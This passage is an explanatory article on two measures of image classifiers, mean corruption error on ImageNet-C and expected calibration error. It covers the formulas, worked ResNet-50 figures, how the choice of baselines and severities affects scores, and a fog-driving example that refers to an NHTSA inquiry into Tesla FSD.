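# Mean corruption error and expected calibration error as measures of image classifiers

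## Why image classifiers are tested on corrupted images and on their confidence

Mean corruption error (mCE) and expected calibration error (ECE) are two measures of the quality of an image classifier, and lower is better for both. An image classifier is a computer program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "bicycle". mCE summarises how often the program picks the wrong label when the picture is noisy, blurry, foggy or digitally degraded. ECE summarises the gap between the program's confidence in its labels and the share of those labels that are right.

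The usual measure of an image classifier is its accuracy on ordinary test images. Accuracy is easy to understand and compare, but it does not show how well the classifier performs on corrupted images, or whether low confidence reliably indicates a likely mistake.

### How a classifier reaches a label and a confidence

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values that a training procedure sets using labelled pictures. For each new picture, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher logit counts in favour of its class.

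Logits are hard to interpret on their own. A function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes and $p_k$ is the resulting probability. The probabilities of all the classes add up to 1.

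Given a picture, a classifier with three classes might compute logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for toad.

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Probability if every logit doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Toad | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. In this example, it predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.66. Confidence cannot fall below 1 divided by the number of classes, so the minimum with three classes is one third.

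The last column is for a network whose logits are twice as large. The classes keep the same order, so the prediction is still "cat", but the confidence rises to 0.86. Two networks can therefore give every test picture the same label and still differ widely in confidence. Temperature scaling, a common correction for confidence, divides all the logits by one fitted number, which changes the confidence without changing the label.

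### Test sets and clean error

Most research on mCE and ECE uses the ImageNet and CIFAR image collections. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain much smaller colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes. Researchers divide each collection into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. For example, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 1.3 million ImageNet images for training and 25,000 each for validation and testing. For each CIFAR collection, it used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

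Clean error is the share of unaltered test images for which the classifier's top-ranked class is wrong. Many papers call this "top-1 error". If a network mislabels 239 of 1,000 unaltered images, its clean error is 23.9% and its accuracy is 76.1%.

That is the ImageNet figure for ResNet-50, a widely used network of the 2010s, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the field's rapid growth, had a clean error of 43.5%. Both are now of historical interest. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports an accuracy of 86.2% for the newer ConvNeXt, or a clean error of 13.8%.

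### Errors on degraded images

Pictures from a working camera often lack the sharpness and good lighting of most clean test pictures. Low light produces noise, fast movement produces motion blur, ice crystals form on lenses, and heavy compression leaves blocks and smears.

A corruption is an algorithm that imitates this kind of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five levels of severity, and published the result as ImageNet-C. The mildest versions are barely noticeable, and the strongest leave little of the picture intact. Where possible, the algorithms also vary the damage within a severity level. For example, the fog algorithm draws a different cloud over each picture.

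Corruptions differ from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker computes to make one particular network fail. Corruption tests measure average performance on images damaged in ways that don't depend on the network, while adversarial tests measure worst-case performance within a limit on the size of the change.

Networks that do better on clean pictures generally do better on corrupted ones too, but there are enough exceptions to justify a separate test. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that greater accuracy accounted for most of the progress on corrupted pictures between AlexNet and ResNet. However, DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4% against 76.7%). Someone choosing between these two networks for an outdoor camera by clean error alone would pick ResNet-50, which does worse on corrupted pictures.

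### Calibration, overconfidence and underconfidence

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Likewise, out of 100 image labels with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. One wrong label cannot show that a confidence of 0.8 was too high, just as one wet day cannot show whether a 70% forecast of rain was good.

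A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. For example, a classifier that assigns 100 labels with 80% confidence in each is overconfident if only 60 are correct and underconfident if 95 are.

In 2017 the concern was that classifiers were overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's was close to its accuracy. The expected calibration error was 16.5% for the ResNet and 4.9% for LeNet.

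The researchers explain this overconfidence by the way networks are trained. Training lowers a penalty that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once a large network labels almost every training picture correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by becoming more confident, and some of that extra confidence is misplaced on new pictures. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on test pictures rose, so the network was getting better at choosing labels but worse at estimating probabilities. Larger networks tended to be more poorly calibrated in the experiments, but the researchers did not claim to have proved which features of modern networks cause the problem.

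More recent networks are often underconfident instead. Hekler and colleagues compared three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones, and found this fault in the newer ones on clean ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate and had an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate and had an ECE of only 0.038. This contradicted earlier research in which accuracy and calibration had improved together. Six designs are a small sample, but they show that a more accurate network is not necessarily better calibrated.

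Underconfidence may be less harmful than overconfidence in some settings, such as medicine, where a cautious prediction is often preferable to one that is too sure. Underconfidence is still a problem wherever a person or other software relies on the classifier's stated confidence.

### Example: a camera in fog

Confidence matters most when a classifier is one part of a larger system. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstacle ahead. The car should then rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake.

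Suppose a vehicle acts on the camera's label only when the confidence is at least 0.8, and otherwise uses another sensor. Two networks each classify 1,000 foggy pictures and get 500 wrong.

- With network A, confidence falls in the fog. Only 300 labels pass the threshold, with an average confidence of 0.9, and 270 of them are right. The vehicle acts on 30 wrong labels.
- With network B, confidence stays high. 800 labels pass the threshold, again with an average confidence of 0.9, but only 440 of them are right. The vehicle acts on 360 wrong labels.

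Both networks have an error rate of 50% in fog, so a measure that counts only errors would rate them equally. They differ in calibration. Among the labels that pass the threshold, A's confidence matches its accuracy of 90%, while B's accuracy is 55%.

An underconfident network causes the vehicle to ignore correct labels. If a network is right on 900 out of 1,000 clear pictures but gives nearly all 1,000 labels a confidence of 0.75, the vehicle will ignore the camera almost all the time.

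The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating a similar situation on real roads involving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras to see the road. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA identifies nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that common conditions had impaired its view or gave no warning until immediately before impact. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

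In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is a stage of investigation and not a finding that the system is defective. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, asks for the maximum distance at which FSD can classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how the system identifies that something is obscuring its view, and mentions confidence scores as one possible method. The agency's March summary gives no confidence figures, so it doesn't show that poor calibration contributed to the crashes. FSD is also far more complex than a program that gives one label to one picture.

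### Where the two metrics came from

ECE is the older measure, and its origins have little to do with images. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) introduced it to evaluate a new method for correcting the probabilities of two-class classifiers. The paper also introduced maximum calibration error (MCE), which measures the largest gap between predicted and observed frequencies. MCE is easy to confuse with mCE, but it has no connection with corrupted images.

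Their experiments used older statistical methods, not image networks. Accuracy alone was not enough for their purpose. For example, on simulated data, a classifier with 99% accuracy had an ECE of 0.14. Correcting its probabilities reduced the ECE to 0.00 but left the accuracy at 99%.

Two years later, Guo and colleagues applied ECE to modern neural networks, testing them on both images and text. They also adapted it to problems with many classes by replacing the probability of one particular outcome, used in the two-class version, with the network's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its top-ranked class. This version ignores how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

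Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced mCE in 2019 together with ImageNet-C. They wanted a common test because earlier studies had each used their own selection of noise and blur, and a fixed set of corruptions makes it harder to pick favourable results. mCE compares a network's errors with those of a baseline network and uses only the predicted classes. The same paper introduced a companion test of whether predictions stay stable under very small changes to an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich explicitly decided not to use the networks' probabilities in that test, because differences in calibration would make networks hard to compare.

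mCE depends only on which class the network chooses for each image, while ECE measures how closely the network's confidence matches its accuracy. Doubling every logit, as in the three-class example, therefore cannot change mCE, but it can change ECE considerably. A high error rate does not necessarily mean a high ECE, because a network that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 0.5 is well calibrated.

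Robustness to corruptions and calibration sometimes, but not always, improve together. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including accuracy, robustness to corruptions and calibration. Models trained on a larger set of images were generally better on all three. Models that first learned from unlabeled images and were then trained fully on ImageNet improved on most of the nine qualities, but not on calibration.

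## How mean corruption error is computed

Mean corruption error (mCE) compares the number of mistakes a trained classifier makes on a fixed collection of corrupted images with the number AlexNet makes on the same images. The score is roughly a percentage of AlexNet's errors, so a network with an mCE of 50 makes about half as many mistakes as AlexNet. The images usually come from ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are smaller collections built the same way.

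### The images in ImageNet-C

The 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C fall into four families.

| Family | Corruption types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, the random arrival of light at the sensor, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing towards an object |
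| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Poor lighting, stretching of small regions, enlargement of a small picture, file compression |

Each type has five severities, which makes 75 conditions. TensorFlow, a machine learning library, provides a copy with 50,000 images per condition, each 224 by 224 pixels. A full test therefore takes 3.75 million predictions.

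Severity levels are settings in the corruption algorithms. The software package YAMLE includes an adapted version of the original code, with the following values for ImageNet-sized images.

| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of the noise (pixel values run from 0 to 1) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | Share of pixel values replaced by extreme ones | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
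| Brightness | Amount added to the brightness (from 0 to 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | Share of the original contrast that remains | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| JPEG compression | JPEG quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

Brightness rises in equal steps from one severity level to the next, but Gaussian noise grows three times as much between severities 4 and 5 as between 1 and 2. The levels also don't match across corruption types, so a picture with severity 3 fog can be much harder to recognise than one with severity 3 brightness.

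For the 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR images, the same code uses gentler settings, with JPEG quality starting at 80 instead of 25. In an early draft of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that tests on images this small did not predict robustness on larger ones.

The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. The project's instructions, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend testing on these stored files instead of regenerating the corruptions, so that everyone uses identical images. Not everyone has done so, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) notes that research groups had prepared the images in slightly different ways. Baseline scores can also differ. The instructions list an mCE of 76.7 for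 the standard ResNet-50 but mention another group whose own ResNet-50 started at 80.6. A gain of two or three points over a figure from another group's paper may therefore mean very little.

### The rule against training on the test corruptions

ImageNet-C tests how well a classifier handles types of image corruption that were not in its training data. People do this well. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that a new Instagram filter rarely stops anyone from recognising what is in a photograph. A network trained on the 15 test corruptions can get a low mCE without this ability, and in that case the score overstates its robustness.

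The 2018 draft ruled out training on any of the 75 conditions. The 2019 paper discourages it and asks researchers who do it anyway to say so clearly. Researchers may use training images from ImageNet or elsewhere, ordinary changes such as cropping and mirroring, and distortions that are not in the test, such as uniform noise.

Researchers still need some corrupted images for choosing a network's settings. For this purpose ImageNet-C has four extra corruption types, one per family:

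- speckle noise, which tends to be stronger where the picture is brighter
- Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours
- spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens
- saturate, which makes colours stronger or weaker.

These four types do not count towards the standard mCE.

Researchers can accidentally break the rule against training on the test corruptions. Fischer and Alemi trained networks for CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment, a standard recipe for altering training pictures. They learned only later that the recipe included changes in brightness and contrast, so they had effectively trained on two of the test corruptions. They still compared their own networks with each other, but warned against comparing the scores directly with those from other research.

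The rule is also harder to apply to networks trained on huge collections of web images, which nobody has checked for blur and noise. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. They argue that a web-trained network may score well because it has seen similar corruptions in training, not because it can handle new ones. Their search shows that the collection contains such images, but not how much they affect any network's score.

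### From errors to a single score

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each corruption type and severity, find the share of images that the classifier labels wrongly. This gives 75 error rates.
2. For each type, add up the error rates at the five severities.
3. Divide each sum by AlexNet's sum for the same type. The result is the corruption error (CE) for that type.
4. Average the 15 corruption errors. The result is the mCE.

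For a classifier $f$, let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be its error rate on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. Its corruption error on that type is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{E_{1,c}^{f} + E_{2,c}^{f} + \dots + E_{5,c}^{f}}{E_{1,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + E_{2,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + \dots + E_{5,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and its mean corruption error is

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c^{f}$$

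Researchers usually multiply both by 100, so AlexNet has a score of exactly 100 on every type and overall.

The division in the third step adjusts for how difficult each corruption is. AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of the pictures with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with changed brightness. A classifier with an error rate of 60% on both would therefore have a corruption error of 65 on impulse noise, which is better than AlexNet, and 106 on brightness, which is worse.

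AlexNet's errors are public, so it doesn't need to be run again. The source code of OpenMMLab's *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error* contains one number for each of the 15 corruption types, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists the same numbers. They are averages over the five severities rather than sums. The result is the same as long as the classifier's errors are also averages, because the numerator and denominator are then both divided by five.

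The OpenMMLab code ignores the four extra corruption types, but it doesn't check that all 15 standard types are present. If someone tests a classifier only on the four kinds of blur, the program averages four corruption errors and still labels the result "mCE".

The same formula works with other baselines. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), for example, uses a ResNet-18 as its baseline, with 19 corruption types. Scores computed with different baselines are not comparable.

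Adding up the error rates hides how they vary with severity. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on Gaussian noise as the severity rises, and another has 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%. Both sums are 250%, so both classifiers have a corruption error of 56. The second would be the better choice for a camera that produces only mild noise.

### Worked example: ResNet-50

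Hendrycks and Dietterich published ResNet-50's corruption errors but not the error rates used to compute them. Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's average error gives those rates.

For Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error is 0.886 and ResNet-50's corruption error is 80, or 0.80 as a fraction. ResNet-50's average error is therefore 0.80 × 0.886, so it mislabels about 71% of the noisy pictures. For brightness, AlexNet's average error is 0.565 and ResNet-50's corruption error is 57, so ResNet-50 mislabels 0.57 × 0.565, or about 32%, of the pictures.

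The next table gives the results for all 15 types. The last column contains the published relative corruption errors, which measure how much the error rises above clean error.

| Corruption type | AlexNet's average error (%) | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error (%), calculated | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 | 107 |
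| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 61 | 97 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 | 89 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 55 | 146 |
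| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 47 | 132 |
| **Average** | **78.9** | **76.7** | **61** | **105.0** |

The 15 rounded corruption errors average 76.9, close to the published mCE of 76.7, which comes from unrounded figures.

A higher corruption error does not always mean more mistakes. ResNet-50 mislabels 71% of pictures with Gaussian noise and 55% of those with elastic transformations, yet its corruption error is lower for the noise (80 against 85). This is because corruption error is measured relative to AlexNet's error, and AlexNet did much worse on the noise.

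### Why mCE is not an error rate

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% means that its error rates on corrupted images are, on average, 76.7% of AlexNet's. It misclassifies about 61% of those images.

An mCE can be higher than 100. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has an mCE of 104.4 because it makes more mistakes than the baseline, AlexNet, on most corruption types. A classifier that mislabelled every picture would have an mCE of about 129. The mCE would equal the average error rate only if the baseline were always wrong, since dividing by an error rate of 100% changes nothing.

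Multiplying an mCE by AlexNet's average error of 78.9% gives a rough error rate. For ResNet-50 this is 60.5%, slightly below the 61% from the full calculation. The two differ because mCE weights errors differently depending on the corruption. One extra percentage point of error on brightness adds 0.12 points to the mCE, while one extra point on impulse noise adds only 0.07, because AlexNet's error on impulse noise is much higher. Fischer and Alemi avoid the confusion by reporting the plain average error next to the mCE.

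### Relative mCE

mCE does not use clean images at all. A network can get a low mCE because corruption hardly affects it, or because it is so accurate to begin with that it still does well after losing a lot of accuracy. Relative mCE separates these cases by measuring how far the error rises above clean error.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula for it is ambiguous. The top half of the fraction in their paper is

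$$\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}$$

Without brackets, the formula could mean subtracting the clean error once from the sum of the five error rates, or subtracting it from each of the five. The published results show which reading is right.

ResNet-50's five error rates on Gaussian noise add up to about 3.55, and AlexNet's add up to 4.43. Their clean errors are 0.239 and 0.435. Subtracting once gives

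$$\frac{3.55 - 0.239}{4.43 - 0.435} \approx 0.83$$

Subtracting at every severity gives

$$\frac{3.55 - 5 \times 0.239}{4.43 - 5 \times 0.435} \approx 1.04$$

The published value is 104, which fits only the second calculation. Across all 15 types, subtracting once leads to a relative mCE of about 80. Subtracting at every severity leads to about 105.4, which matches the published 105.0 apart from rounding. The formula with its brackets is therefore

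$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Relative mCE is the average of this value over the 15 corruption types. Later papers, including *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) and *DFM-X* (2023), include the brackets.

For brightness, the formula gives (0.322 − 0.239) ÷ (0.565 − 0.435), or about 64%. The published figure is 62%. The difference comes from rounding. A corruption error reported as 57% could be anything from 56.5% to 57.5% before rounding, so the relative value could be anywhere from about 62% to 66%.

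Brightness raises AlexNet's error by only 13 percentage points, and dividing by such a small number magnifies small differences in the numerator. JPEG compression has the same problem, since it raises AlexNet's error by only about 17 points. It raises SqueezeNet's error by about 39 points, so SqueezeNet's relative corruption error for JPEG compression is 229, although its ordinary corruption error is 134. One or two such corruption types can raise the average across all types.

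Relative mCE can also mislead unless it is reported with the clean error. A program that picks one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random is wrong 99.9% of the time, whether or not the image is corrupted. Because corruption does not raise its error, its relative mCE is 0, the same as a perfectly robust classifier's.

### What the first tests found

The 2019 results are now history, but they show how the two scores can disagree.

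| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

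Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7 while relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0. On average, corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 78.9%, or 35 percentage points, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 61%, or 37 points. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures because it starts from a lower clean error. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed.

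That conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points. AlexNet correctly classifies 56.5% of clean pictures and 21% of corrupted ones, so it keeps a little over a third of its accuracy. ResNet-50 drops from 76.1% to 39% and keeps about half. By this proportional measure, robustness improved. A more accurate network has more correct answers to lose, which counts against it in relative mCE.

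The newer designs in the table did better on both scores. DenseNet and ResNeXt networks combine the results of more of their internal steps than a ResNet does. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE. Its relative mCE is also 12 points lower, so it does better on corrupted pictures because it loses less accuracy on them. ResNeXt-50's clean error is only one point below ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower. Larger versions of the same design also did better, with mCE falling by 7 points from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 and by 6 from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101.

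Ranking older designs by clean error could also be misleading. VGG-19 made fewer mistakes than ResNet-18 on clean images but had a higher mCE.

The score covers many types of corruption because a test with only one type could make a method look successful even if it raised the error on the others. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich tried removing noise from every picture before ResNet-50 classified it, and the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that this step probably also smoothed away fine details in pictures without noise, which raised the error on other corruption types by more than it lowered the error on noise.

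### Scores since 2019

Much lower scores are now possible. The best mCE on the ImageNet-C project's leaderboard for ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet is 53.6. That network's clean error is 24.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50's, so the improvement comes entirely from better handling of corrupted images.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for a network of the same name, which has about 7 billion parameters and learned from unlabeled images. If its errors are spread over the corruption types much as AlexNet's were, it mislabels about 15% of corrupted pictures, compared with 11.6% of clean ones. Its score is not directly comparable with ResNet-50's, because DINOv3 learned from far more pictures than ImageNet's training set contains and was tested on larger images, 512 by 512 pixels.

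Clean error still does not reliably predict mCE among such networks. SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text, has a slightly lower clean error than DINOv3 in the same tests (10.9% against 11.6%), but its mCE is 30.0, about 50% higher than DINOv3's.

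## How the choice of corruptions, severities and baseline affects mCE

A network's mCE depends partly on the design of the benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 corruption types, five severities for each, and AlexNet as the baseline. Other choices can change the score and even how networks rank. Training data also affects mCE, because a network may have been trained on images that resemble the test images.

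### How the baseline weights each corruption

Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives each corruption type its own weight. Let $\bar{E}_c^{f}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$, averaged over the five severities. The mCE is then a weighted sum of error rates:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f} = \sum_{c} w_c\,\bar{E}_c^{f}, \qquad w_c = \frac{1}{15\,\bar{E}_c^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Corruption types on which AlexNet made fewer mistakes have more weight in mCE. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* lists AlexNet error rates of 0.565 on brightness and 0.923 on impulse noise, so one percentage point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise.

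The next table adds up these weights for each family of corruptions.

| Family | Number of types | Share of the weight in a plain average | Share of the weight in mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3 | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| Blur | 4 | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| Weather | 4 | 26.7% | 27.6% |
| Digital | 4 | 26.7% | 29.7% |

The weights differ modestly between corruption families and more between individual types. Brightness, JPEG compression and elastic transformation make up a fifth of the types but account for more than a quarter of the weight.

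As a result, mCE and the plain average error can rank two networks differently. Suppose a small test contains only brightness and impulse noise.

| Network | Error on brightness | Error on impulse noise | Plain average error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 50.0% | 64.5 |
| B | 42% | 55% | 48.5% | 67.0 |

Network B makes fewer mistakes, but network A has the better mCE. B's error is 15 points lower on impulse noise and 12 points higher on brightness. To make up for those 12 points in the mCE, B would need an advantage of almost 20 points on impulse noise. The same would happen on the full test if the two networks tied on the other 13 corruption types.

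The weights give equal credit for the same relative improvement over AlexNet on any corruption type. A network that halves AlexNet's error rate on one type lowers its mCE by 3.3 points, whether that type is easy or hard. However, the weights also make mistakes on some types count more than mistakes on others, although a wrong label is equally wrong in a noisy picture and a bright one. Someone who wants to know how many mistakes to expect needs the unweighted average error rate or, better still, the error rates for the conditions in which their camera will be used.

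A stronger baseline can make the weights more unequal. ResNet-50 mislabels about 32% of the brightness images and 77% of those with impulse noise, so with ResNet-50 as the baseline, a percentage point of error on brightness would count about 2.4 times as much as one on impulse noise. Changing the baseline can also change the ranking. A third network with errors of 35% on brightness and 60% on impulse noise would beat network A with AlexNet as the baseline (an mCE of 63.5 against 64.5) but lose to it with ResNet-50 (94 against 92).

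### Why published scores are hard to compare

Some researchers use other baselines. Fischer and Alemi report an mCE of 52.0 for one of their CIFAR-10 networks, but they took their baseline from another CIFAR-10 paper, so the score doesn't mean that the network makes about half as many mistakes as AlexNet. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines mCE for any baseline and any set of corruptions. It introduces DeepBench, a program for testing networks in specialised fields, which generates a list of corruptions for each field. Such a list may suit the field better than fog and snow, but the scores aren't comparable with those from ImageNet-C.

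The number of corruption types also varies. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) averages accuracy over 95 conditions, the 75 standard ones plus 20 from the four extra types. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) also uses all 19 types for its CIFAR tests. The number of types makes little difference for AlexNet, whose average error on ImageNet-C is 78.9% with 15 types and 78.1% with 19. It could matter more for a network whose developers used the extra types to choose its settings, as the benchmark's rules allow.

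Reported mCEs can also differ in the image size used. *DINOv2* (2023) reports an mCE of 31.5 for the "large" version of its network, with images 224 pixels wide. *DINOv3* reports 24.1 for the bigger "giant" version of the same network, with images 448 pixels wide. We can't separate the effect of the bigger network from that of the bigger images using these two figures alone.

Comparing mCE scores is safest when one research group has tested all the networks in the same way. When scores come from different papers, readers need to check whether the researchers used the same baseline, corruption types, severities and image size, and whether they used the stored ImageNet-C files.

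### Whether severity levels are equally hard

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a network's accuracy on two corruption types in the CIFAR test sets could differ by more than 40 percentage points at the same severity, and that these gaps grew with severity. At severity 1, ordinary networks such as ResNet-18 reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which left almost no room to measure an improvement.

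Refined versions of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C reset the strength of each corruption so that ResNets would reach roughly the same accuracy on every type at a given severity. The target accuracy for CIFAR-10-C is about 85% at severity 1 and 50% at severity 5. For CIFAR-100-C, it falls from 60% at severity 1 to 20% at severity 5, in steps of 10 points.

| Refined test set | Network | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
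|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18 | 86.0% | 79.0% | 70.0% | 61.8% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-50 | 88.1% | 80.2% | 70.2% | 61.7% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-18 | 59.9% | 50.8% | 40.9% | 30.8% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 55.8% | 45.5% | 35.1% | 23.9% |

These averages are close to the targets, but the results for individual corruption types are less even. At severity 5 of the refined CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18's accuracy ranges from 46.6% on defocus blur to 54.7% on snow, a gap of 8 points. The levels are less equal for the larger ResNet-50, whose accuracy ranges from 39.7% on defocus blur to 57.2% on contrast, a gap of more than 17 points, though this is still much better than 40 points. Hu and colleagues tested only ResNets, so the levels could be further apart for networks with a different design.

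Setting severity levels by ResNet performance also changes what "severity" means. Hu and colleagues describe the original levels as based on how people perceive the corruption, while the refined levels depend on how much it affects one family of networks. If ResNets are unusually bad at recognising noisy pictures, the new method makes the noise milder until they do as well as on other corruptions, so the test no longer reveals that weakness.

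If the baseline network had the same error rate on every corruption type, dividing by that rate would give every type equal weight in the mCE, and networks would rank exactly as they do by plain average error.

At severity 5, by contrast, a test image may be too damaged to be useful. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the corruptions in ImageNet-C as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing". If the damage hides the object, we can learn little about the network from a wrong label, because the image may no longer contain the information needed for the right one.

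Some researchers test only at severity 5. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does so for ImageNet-C and both CIFAR test sets, following earlier work on networks that adjust themselves to test images. This choice has a large effect on the result. For example, if a network's error rises in equal steps from 30% at severity 1 to 70% at severity 5, its average error is 50% over all five levels, compared with 70% at severity 5 alone.

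### Training pictures that resemble the test corruptions

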